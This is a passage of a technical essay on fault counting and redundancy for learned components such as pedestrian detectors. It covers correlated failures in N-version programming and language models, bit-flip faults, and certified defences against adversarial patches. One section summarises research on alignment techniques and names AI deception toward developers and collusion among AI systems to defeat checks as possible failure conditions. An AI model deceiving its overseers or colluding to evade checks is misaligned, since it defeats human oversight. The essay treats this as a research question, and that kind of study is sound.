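A higher count does not help tell good designs from bad ones. With 2k + 1 detectors, the vote fails when at least k + 1 of them miss, and for small p the probability of this is roughly proportional to pᵏ⁺¹. The miss probabilities of the detectors in the two cars differ by a factor of 10,000, so the risks differ by a factor of about 10,000ᵏ⁺¹, which is a hundred million at level 1 and a trillion at level 2. Matching the second car with the poorer detectors would take 15 of them. That design would count as level 7, although its risk would be about the same as that of the level 1 car with three good detectors.

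These figures assume that the detectors fail independently, which makes redundancy look more effective. Detectors trained on similar images may well miss the same people, which would make the count even less informative.

### Hardware needs failure rates too

A hardware engineer could reply that none of this is specific to learned components. Butler's criticism of fault counts used the same arithmetic, since five poor sensors can fail more often than three good ones. The engineer could argue that if differences in failure rates did not make the count meaningless for sensors, they should not make it meaningless for detectors.

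Learned components differ from conventional ones in what engineers may assume about a channel with no fault. They take a fault-free pressure sensor to be accurate to within 2 bar, so the claim that the design is safe under any single fault holds whatever the failure rate.

With two-out-of-three voting, the guarantee that the output is correct when at most one channel has a fault does not hold for learned detectors, because two of them can miss the same person on the same evening with no fault in any channel. The guarantee holds again only if "fault" is taken to mean "wrong output on this occasion". It then follows from the voting rule alone and would hold even for three detectors that were wrong half the time, so the information about safety has to come from the error rate.

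A channel's errors come from two sources:

P(wrong output) = P(fault) × P(wrong output, if there is a fault) + P(no fault) × P(wrong output, if there is no fault)

For the sensor, the second term is close to zero, so nearly every wrong reading can be traced to a fault. For a detector, the second term may be much larger than the first. Suppose the detector's computer has a fault on one demand in a million, and the detector misses one person in a hundred even when nothing is faulty. Then at most about one miss in 10,000 comes from a fault, and a count of faults covers only a tiny share of the danger.

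Sensors and learned components differ partly in degree, because a healthy sensor can also make errors, for example when interference briefly pushes it outside its tolerance. Fault counting works for sensors because such errors are rare enough to ignore or to treat as faults. It could also work for a learned component if somebody showed that its errors without faults were equally rare, which would require measuring their rate.

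Repair also works differently for learned components. Once two sensors have outvoted a third, the controller can stop using it and a mechanic can replace it, but a detector that misses a pedestrian has no broken part to replace. Detectors make errors so often that removing each one after its first error would leave none within a few minutes of driving.

### Setting a threshold

Schneider handled partial hardware failures with a specification that states which behaviour counts as faulty. Engineers can write one for the detector as well. Burton lists a maximum number of successive errors among the requirements developers can place on a learned component. A single missed frame rarely matters, because the next image arrives a fraction of a second later, so engineers might say the detector has failed only when it misses a person in three frames in a row. Two people with the same recording and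 the same marked images would then agree on whether the detector failed, and each failure would be a separate event.

The threshold does not settle how often that event happens. Suppose the detector misses a visible person in 1 per cent of frames. If misses are independent from one frame to the next, the probability of missing three particular frames is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

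Successive frames are seldom independent, since they show the same person in the same coat and the same light. Suppose that after a miss, the detector misses the next frame as well with a probability of 0.9. The probability is then:

0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, or about 0.8 per cent

This is 8,100 times higher, although both detectors miss 1 per cent of frames and have to meet the same threshold. If a person is in view for 50 frames per encounter, the independent detector misses at least three frames in a row in about one of every 21,000 encounters, and the other detector in about one of every 22.

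Even if the engineers counted a failure only after ten missed frames in a row, the persistent detector would still be far from safe. If misses were independent, the probability of missing ten particular frames in a row would be 1 in 100 billion billion, but for the persistent detector it would be about 0.4 per cent. The engineers would have to measure the persistence separately at dusk and in other difficult conditions, because the average over all conditions can hide long runs of misses.

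Engineers can also set a threshold on the wrong quantity. Uber's system tracked the woman in Tempe from its first detection until the crash, so the detector would have passed a limit on consecutive missed frames. A limit on consecutive frames without the label "pedestrian" would have detected the failure. But that limit would also count a failure when a system labeled a cyclist's passenger a cyclist and predicted her path correctly.

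The right number of frames depends on how much time the car has. At 45 mph, a car with Uber's braking limits covers 20 metres a second and needs about 40 metres to stop. If it could first see a person at 100 metres, it would have about three seconds to spare, or 30 frames at ten frames a second. At 50 metres it would have less than half a second, or about four frames. One fixed threshold would be too strict on an open road and too lax beside a row of parked vans, so any threshold has to come with the speeds, sight distances and other conditions it applies to.

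So far, manufacturers have mostly chosen the threshold themselves. Uber decided what counted as an emergency and how long its software should hold back. Ford decided that automatic braking needed a confidence of 5. Both companies had to weigh missed hazards against false alarms, and they had a reason to avoid false alarms, which annoy customers and can cause crashes. The people most at risk from a missed detection, such as a pedestrian or the driver of a stopped car, had no part in the decision.

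If the manufacturer sets the threshold, the fault count can also rise without any change to the car. A developer who counted runs of three missed frames as failures last year, but counts only runs of at least five this year, will report fewer failures from the same detector. Schneider valued fault counts partly because a designer could not raise them by choosing better parts, but moving the threshold can raise the count without improving either the parts or the architecture.

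After its 2026 investigation, the NTSB called for stronger federal guidelines and performance standards for the safety features of partly automated cars. According to its report, a recently issued federal standard already includes performance requirements for situations like the two Ford crashes, in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle at motorway speed in the dark. A common standard would stop manufacturers from setting their own performance thresholds, but a car that passes the tests can still fail to detect people at an unknown rate in situations the tests leave out.

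## Do redundant learned components fail independently?

The risk figures for the two cars with three pedestrian detectors assumed that each detector misses people independently of the others. Hardware engineers have a simple way to calculate the effect of channels failing together. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how often this happens in software, and more recently they have measured it in learned systems.

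### What a few shared failures do

In the beta-factor model, engineers split each channel's failures into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that disable every channel at once, and the rest strike each channel separately. If p is the chance that one channel fails on a demand, a two-out-of-three group loses its function with a probability of roughly:

P(function lost) ≈ βp + 3 × ((1 − β) × p)²

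For the brake-pressure sensors, p was 1 in 1,000. If β is 5 per cent, shared causes contribute 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, and separate failures contribute about 0.0000027. The total is about 5 in 100,000, compared with about 3 in a million for independent sensors. Five sensors with a majority vote would do hardly any better, because the 5 in 100,000 from shared causes would remain.

Shared failures increase the miss rate by a larger factor when the individual detectors are more reliable. If 5 per cent of each detector's misses are shared, the car whose detectors each miss 1 person in 100 would miss about 8 people in 10,000 instead of 3. The car whose detectors each miss 1 in a million would miss about 5 in 100 million instead of 3 in a trillion, which is roughly 17,000 times as many.

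The model is a method of calculation and does not explain why channels fail together. It also needs a value for β. Engineers can estimate β for hardware from past failures and from how well a design separates its channels, but for programs and trained networks they have to measure how often the channels fail together.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate people write programs to the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. Its supporters hoped that different programmers would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

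Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone from one specification, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out mistakes the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared every output with that of a trusted reference program.

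Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog analysis, estimates that independent failures would have produced 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so a common classroom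 does not explain them.

Voting still reduced failures. The programs failed on average 7 times in 10,000, while groups of three with a majority vote failed about 4 times in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, their failure rates would have implied about 1 failure in a million for those groups. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) caution in *Modelling software design diversity* that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

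### A five-year quarrel

Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They called its programming process casual, its problem small and its testing inadequate, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams wrote a program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

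Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. A vote goes wrong when most programs fail on the same input, and in their experiment seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of the code had often caused this. The UCLA team had not published a test for independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the programmers had little room to differ. Knight and Leveson also disputed that better testing would have helped, because a separate study of eight programs had found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures.

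NASA's follow-up, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, is the best evidence on who was right. It covered 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics was on the team. The programs again failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 6 in 1,000 to 0.2 in 1,000.

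All these experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications, and they never claimed that voting was useless. The experiments do show that we can't assume programs fail independently just because the programmers worked separately. Aviation and car rules that give credit for separately developed parts rely on evidence of separation, which is weaker than evidence that the parts fail independently.

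### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how programmers who never speak to each other can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on input x. If an engineer picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)², exactly as for independent failures. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance has to be averaged over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

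P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of one program, and E[θ]² is the result of multiplying two such rates. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and a program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. One program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 input in 1,000. Two such programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the 1 in a million expected if they failed independently. The rate is higher because the first program's failure shows that the input is hard, and the second program fails on one hard input in ten. A two-out-of-three vote would fail on about 2.8 inputs in 10,000, so a single program fails less than four times as often as the vote.

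The same calculation applies to the detector that misses 15 per cent of people at dusk but only 1 per cent on average. Three such detectors, trained separately and with independent errors on any given scene, would all miss about 3 in 1,000 people at dusk. Multiplying their average miss rates, which ignores the effect of dusk, gives 1 in a million. Almost all of the joint misses would happen at dusk.

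Majority voting makes things worse in conditions where each detector misses more than half the people. If three detectors each miss 60 per cent of people in some condition, independently of one another, the chance that at least two miss the same person is about 65 per cent, and the chance that a majority miss approaches 100 per cent as more detectors are added.

In Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, redundant hardware parts can also fail together because their chance of failing varies with the conditions they work in. Identical pumps are all more likely to fail in a hot room than in a cool one, even if no single event disables them all.

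Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, for real software, since this would take many separately written programs. It is easier for a trained network, because a developer can train twenty copies from different starting weights, run them on the same images and count how many miss each pedestrian. The counts measure how difficulty varies for one training recipe, but only across the pedestrians in the test images.

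### Choosing methods that differ

Engineers can also try to make the hard inputs different for each channel. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, two channels can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard for method A, a completely different 1 per cent are hard for B, and neither method fails on any others. Then they never fail together. If instead half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, and each fails on a tenth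 of its own hard inputs, both fail on 5 inputs in 100,000. That is half the rate for two programs from the same method, but fifty times the rate that independence predicts.

Littlewood and colleagues think that negative covariance may be little more than a mathematical curiosity, and that nobody could currently justify assuming it for a real system. They do think it reasonable to expect some benefit from using different methods, provided the methods are about equally good on average. If one method is much less reliable, combining it with the better method can give a worse result than using two versions made by the better method, even if the two methods are very different.

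These results hold for systems in which one working channel is enough. Under a two-out-of-three vote, differences between channels can make failures more frequent. Suppose glare, dusk and rain each affect a separate 1 per cent of encounters. Detector A always misses people in glare and at dusk, B at dusk and in rain, and C in rain and in glare. Each detector alone fails in 2 per cent of encounters, but two detectors fail in each condition, so the vote fails in 3 per cent. Three copies of detector A would fail in only 2 per cent. If the car braked whenever any one detector reported a person, the three different detectors would miss nobody, but the car would also brake for every false alarm.

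### Programs written by AI agents

AI coding agents have made it cheap to write several versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification, using agents in place of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests.

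Two or more of the 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. A small number of recurring mistakes caused these shared failures, and Ron and colleagues traced many of the mistakes to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Using different programming languages did little to make the programs fail on different inputs. Shape of Code found 426 inputs on which at least two Pascal programs failed, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Across all the programs, only 429 inputs made at least two fail, so at least 416 of these must have made two or more programs fail in each language.

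Voting still cut the average failure rate by about a factor of three, from 387 in a million for a single program to 131 for a group of three. For the students' programs, the reduction was more than tenfold. About two-thirds of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. The finished programs were ordinary code, so the experiment tested learned systems as programmers. It did not test how far learned systems agree when their own answers are the output.

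### When language models are wrong together

Large language models, which generate text and answer questions, are convenient for measuring this, because public leaderboards keep the answers of many models to the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched:

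| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |

On the HuggingFace leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. Models of similar size also agreed more often. So using different suppliers and using different architectures each reduced shared errors a little. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A developer who chooses the three most accurate models may therefore get three that make many of the same mistakes.

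Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Random guessing underestimates how often unrelated models would give the same wrong answer, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for a set of difficult science questions. For each pair of models, it uses the other models' answers to estimate how often the pair's wrong answers to a particular question would match anyway. The reason for a match hardly matters in a vote, however, because the voter will choose a tempting wrong option if most of the models do.

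Voting can gain little when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because the other 14 models were weaker. Even so, 15 independent models that were each right only 70 per cent of the time would reach about 95 per cent by majority vote.

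Language models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three competing companies, on 568 questions about future events. A correlation of 0 means that errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. The three pairs of models had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, while those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The models' correlations were about the same after excluding questions whose answers they might have seen in training. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events mislead every forecaster, but humans face the same surprises and their errors are much less correlated.

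### Detectors, cameras and radar

None of these studies tested pedestrian detectors, and a percentage measured on a law exam cannot be used as β for a car. They still give reasons to doubt that pedestrian detectors fail independently, because detectors trained for the same job also share hard cases, and often images and labelling rules.

An engineer can measure how often two detectors fail together by running both on the same inputs. For two finished channels, Littlewood and colleagues show that the probability of both failing is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their failures on the inputs they meet in use. Suppose two detectors process recordings of the same 10,000 pedestrians and each misses 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss about one pedestrian. If both miss 30, the pair misses 3 in 1,000, and adding the second detector has reduced misses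 by a factor of about three instead of a hundred. The engineer would need to repeat the count for dusk, rain and other hard conditions, because the covariance changes with the mix of conditions.

Testing two detectors together cannot easily confirm a very low joint failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many. Showing with the same confidence that both detectors miss the same person less than once in a million would therefore require about 4.6 million pedestrians with no joint miss. Assuming independence is tempting partly because an engineer could then test each detector on a few thousand people and multiply the two miss rates.

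Using different types of sensor is a more promising way to make channels fail on different inputs than retraining copies of one network. Darkness blinds a camera but does not affect a radar, so at least some of the inputs that are hard for each should differ. Littlewood and colleagues accept this kind of argument for the physical failures of sensors, but warn that it does not extend to design mistakes in the processing behind them. The same developers may have built both the camera and radar channels and overlooked the same kind of road user in each, and the same software may combine their outputs. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash had both a camera and a radar, and it still failed to detect the stopped car in time. One crash is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that two sensor types can leave a car without a usable detection at the same moment.

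### Seven ways to make general-purpose AI safe

Researchers working on the safety of general-purpose AI face the same question about alignment techniques, which are ways of training or building AI systems so that they do not cause harm. No known technique is fully dependable, so many researchers propose using several together, which they call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures coincide perfectly.

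Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for seven conditions that could defeat them:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety in money or lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in training, a system starts pretending to share its developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat checks on one another.
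- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, leads to harmful behaviour in many other areas.
- **Checking:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a system that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the kind they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation |
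| Learning from AI feedback | An AI rates outputs against written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers find and alter the network's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
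| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation |

The techniques that are easiest to add to today's models share the most weaknesses. In Dung and Mai's analysis, learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, so neither makes up for a weakness in the other. Debate and representation engineering share only one, a dependence on safe behaviour carrying over from training to new situations, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. They found that only Scientist AI avoids this dependence, but they expect it to produce much less capable systems for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to use it.

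Dung and Mai made their comparison by reasoning from the literature, without running experiments, and they call their results exploratory and uncertain. Their own discussion makes some entries in their summary table debatable. They count extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI there, but the table marks it as unclear. They also say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks both as no problem.

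Two techniques that share a weakness may still fail on different occasions. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, Dung and Mai list the inputs that are probably hard for each technique, but do not estimate how common those inputs are or how often each technique fails on them. Calculating how much protection a second technique adds would require both numbers.

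## Which faults in and around a learned component can still be counted?

Engineers can count corruptions, which are changes to something that had a known original. Examples are a flipped bit in the computer's memory, a sticker on a road sign, a forged training image and a sensor that sends false readings. When a detector misses a pedestrian with nothing broken, there is no faulty unit to count. Researchers have proved how many corruptions of each kind certain systems tolerate.

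These proofs define level k in the same way as for hardware, but the property they prove is different. For the pressure sensors, the controller's value had to be within 2 bar of the true pressure. For a learned component, the output usually has to be the same as it would have been without the corruption, or close to it. If the detector overlooks a man in a dark coat when nothing is corrupted, this kind of guarantee means only that it will still overlook him when somebody tampers with it.

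### Dead neurons

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a function that in many designs keeps the output between 0 and 1. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) treats a network as a set of small computers that fail independently. A crashed neuron sends 0 to the rest of the network.

In a network with one layer of neurons, the output is the sum of the neurons' values, each multiplied by its output weight. Suppose the network is normally within ε′ of the right answer and has to stay within ε, and w is the largest output weight. A crashed neuron changes the sum by at most w, so k crashes change it by at most k × w. The network therefore tolerates k crashes if:

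k ≤ (ε − ε′) ÷ w

If a network's output is normally within 0.015 of the right answer and must stay within 0.1, and no output weight is above 0.01, the network tolerates the crash of any 8 neurons. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that the bound is tight, so nobody could guarantee a higher number from these three values alone.

The tolerance comes from spare capacity, so a network with only the minimum number of neurons for its task tolerates no crashes. Duplicating every neuron and halving the output weights raises the number of tolerated crashes from 8 to 17 without changing the output. The network then has twice as many neurons that can crash, so the count means little without the total number of neurons.

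In a deeper network, an early neuron's crash disturbs every neuron that uses its value. With two layers, f₁ crashes in the first and f₂ in the second are tolerable if:

f₁ × K × w₂ × (N₂ − f₂) × w₃ + f₂ × w₃ < ε − ε′

Here N₂ is the number of neurons in the second layer, w₂ the largest weight between the layers, w₃ the largest output weight, and K the steepest slope of the function inside each neuron. If N₂ is 100, w₂ is 0.1, w₃ is 0.01 and K is a quarter, a first-layer crash can add up to 0.025 to the output error and a second-layer crash up to 0.01. With the same accuracy figures as before, the network tolerates 8 crashes in the second layer, or 3 in the first, or 2 in the first together with 3 in the second, so the engineer gets a list of allowed combinations rather than a single number.

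These figures assume that a failed neuron stops sending values. If it can send any value at all, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that no network tolerates even one failure, because a large enough value outweighs all the other neurons together. A network can tolerate such failures only if something limits the values a neuron can send.

Testing every combination of failures is rarely possible. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them to radiation over ten years. Engineers would have to test about 2 × 10⁴⁰ damaged networks, each on every possible input. The paper's formula for bounding the resulting output error needs only the weights and the network's shape, but it assumes the worst neurons fail on the worst input, which can be far too pessimistic for random breakdowns.

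In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (2019), El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues replace the count of faults with a probability. They call a network fault-tolerant if random crashes have at most a chosen small probability of pushing its extra error past a chosen limit. They also prove that estimating the average error from random crashes is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method works for every network. Their method works for wide layers in which neighbouring neurons do similar jobs.

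Neuron counts are of limited use for the example car for two reasons. Neurons are separate physical parts only on special "neuromorphic" chips. On an ordinary processor, one bad circuit may compute thousands of them. The formula also needs ε′, the network's distance from the right answer on every input. Nobody has this figure for pedestrians, because developers know the right answers only for images that people have labelled. An engineer can still use the formula to show that damage moves the output by no more than 0.085, but not that the undamaged output was right.

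### Flipped bits

On ordinary chips, the natural unit for counting faults is a bit of memory, which radiation or a defect can flip from 0 to 1 or back. The effect depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format stores a number as one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets its size, and seven for the remaining digits. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RangeGuard* that flipping one of the last seven bits changes a number by at most half its value. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, so this fault is close to that of the neuron that can send any value.

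Ko and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They flipped top exponent bits at random, with an average of 0.15 flips per run, and 1 run in 100 still performed little better than guessing. One flip can therefore be enough to cause such a drop, so the unprotected model has level 0 for flipped bits. An image classifier in the same study withstood error rates 100 to 1,000 times higher than the language models did.

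Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how bit flips affect three image classifiers. A single random bit flip in the weights made about 2 per cent of otherwise correct classifications wrong, and over 99 per cent of those errors came from flips in the top exponent bit. Ten flips in the sign and exponent bits made at least half of the otherwise correct classifications wrong.

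Their remedy is a range check. Before the network goes into use, engineers run many ordinary images through it and record the highest and lowest values that each layer produces. The deployed software then resets any value outside those limits, for example to zero. This cut the spoiled classifications to about 1 per cent or less. In a test with traffic-camera images, the most common dangerous mistake caused by flipped weights was classifying a pedestrian as a car, and the best checks prevented over 99 per cent of these. *Global Clipper* (2024) extends range checks to object detectors built on transformers, the type of network behind language models, in which one flipped bit can affect the whole image.

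Error-correcting memory gives a count of the faults it can handle. It stores extra check bits with each block of data, and a standard code corrects any one flipped bit in a block and detects any two. Range checks lower the error rate but give no such count, because a flipped bit can do harm while leaving the value within its limits.

RangeGuard, the scheme that Ko and colleagues propose, uses the same number of check bits but counts something more relevant to a network. It works as follows:

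1. The memory controller takes a block of eight 32-bit numbers and assigns each number to one of 16 ranges.
2. It computes check bits from the eight range labels and stores them with the block.
3. When it reads the block, it works out the labels again and uses the check bits to find any that have changed.
4. It can correct up to two wrong labels. It replaces each affected number with a typical value from the correct range.

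The scheme tolerates two out-of-range numbers per block, even if all 64 of their bits are wrong, and ignores any number of smaller changes. Like a majority vote, its code needs two extra symbols for every symbol it corrects, so its four check symbols can correct two. The repaired numbers are only approximate. The guarantee covers only the size of each number, so Ko and colleagues had to test whether the model stayed accurate. Accuracy held at rates up to one flipped bit in a million and fell slightly at one in 100,000.

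A count of bit flips doesn't include where or when they happen. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in simulated traffic, each flipping two bits in the network of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. When they chose two weights at random and flipped their sign bits at a random moment, the car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5 per cent of runs. When they searched for the most harmful bits and flipped them at a dangerous moment, it came too close in 42 per cent of runs and hit the vehicle in about 25 per cent. A hardware engineer would use the worse result, since a level has to hold for every combination of faults. The standard memory code would have detected both flips but could not have corrected them, so the car would also need a safe response to the alarm.

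The timing of a fault also matters in language models. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that faults do more harm while a model is reading the prompt or producing its first word than they do later. Engineers cannot test one fault at a time and add up the results. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, warn that the effects of several faults interact, and that a network may work adequately up to some number of faults and then suddenly fail.

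### Altered pixels

An attacker can try to fool the detector by altering what the camera sees, without tampering with the computer. A certificate is a proof that no alteration of a particular image within stated limits changes its label. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) compares several certificates that hold when an attacker changes any r pixels to any values.

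One method splits an image's pixels into groups. The classifier labels the image once for each group, seeing only that group's pixels with the rest blanked out, and the method outputs the most common label. Suppose an image of 1,024 pixels is split into 64 groups, and the classifier returns "pedestrian" for 45 of them and "cyclist" for 9. One altered pixel can affect only its own group's label, so at worst it switches one label from "pedestrian" to "cyclist" and reduces the lead of 36 by two. "Pedestrian" therefore stays ahead even if any 17 pixels are altered.

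Another method classifies an image many times, each time keeping a few randomly chosen pixels and blanking out the others, and takes the most common label. If the classifier sees 50 pixels out of 1,000 and an attacker has altered 5, about 77 per cent of the random selections contain no altered pixel. The attack can therefore change at most about 23 per cent of the votes, and a label that wins more than 73 per cent of them keeps its majority. The method can try only a sample of the possible selections, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9 per cent.

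Researchers summarise such results as the largest r at which at least half of the test images have a correct, certified label. The remaining images may have a smaller certificate or none, so the figure is not a level for the whole classifier.

### Stickers on road signs

A sticker changes many pixels, all in one place. PatchCleanser, a 2022 method, uses this to certify labels against any single patch up to a given size. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to German road signs, with a square patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image.

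The method uses 36 square masks in a grid, each of which blanks out part of the image. The masks overlap enough that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The classifier then works as follows:

1. It labels the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the labels agree, that is the answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the label stays the same with every second mask, that label is the answer.
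3. If no differing label passes this test, the majority label is the answer.

To certify an image that has no patch, engineers check that the classifier labels it correctly under each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks, 666 labels in all.

For the proof, suppose somebody adds a patch to a certified image and mask A covers it. The masked image is then identical to the original under mask A, so its label is correct, and it stays correct whichever second mask the classifier adds. If all 36 labels agree in step 1, they match the label under mask A, so the answer is correct. If they disagree, a wrong label from another mask cannot pass step 2, because adding mask A hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the label under mask A differs from it and passes step 2, so the classifier returns the correct label. If the majority label is correct,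 no other label passes, and the classifier returns the majority.

The certificate thus tolerates one patch because the classifier labels the image correctly under any two masks. By the same reasoning, tolerating two patches would require correct labels under every combination of up to four masks, which is 66,711 labels per image. Four masks can also hide almost a third of a sign.

Even two masks proved difficult for road signs. Saxena and colleagues found that a normally trained network, ResNet-50, was right on 99.2 per cent of untouched signs, but PatchCleanser could certify only 4.8 per cent. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, and without them 30, 50 and 80 look alike. In a smaller network, the four central masks raised the error rate to between 50 and 59 per cent, and not one of the 651 speed-limit signs earned a certificate. Saxena and colleagues then trained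 the networks on images with pairs of masks already in place, which forced them to use whatever remained visible. The certified share for ResNet-50 rose to 60 per cent:

| ResNet-50 on 2,000 signs | Correct on untouched signs | Correct on signs with a patch | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, no masks | 99.2 per cent | 76.6 per cent | None |
| Normal training, PatchCleanser | 96.1 per cent | 74.6 per cent | 4.8 per cent |
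| Training with masks, PatchCleanser | 93.7 per cent | 85.7 per cent | 60.0 per cent |

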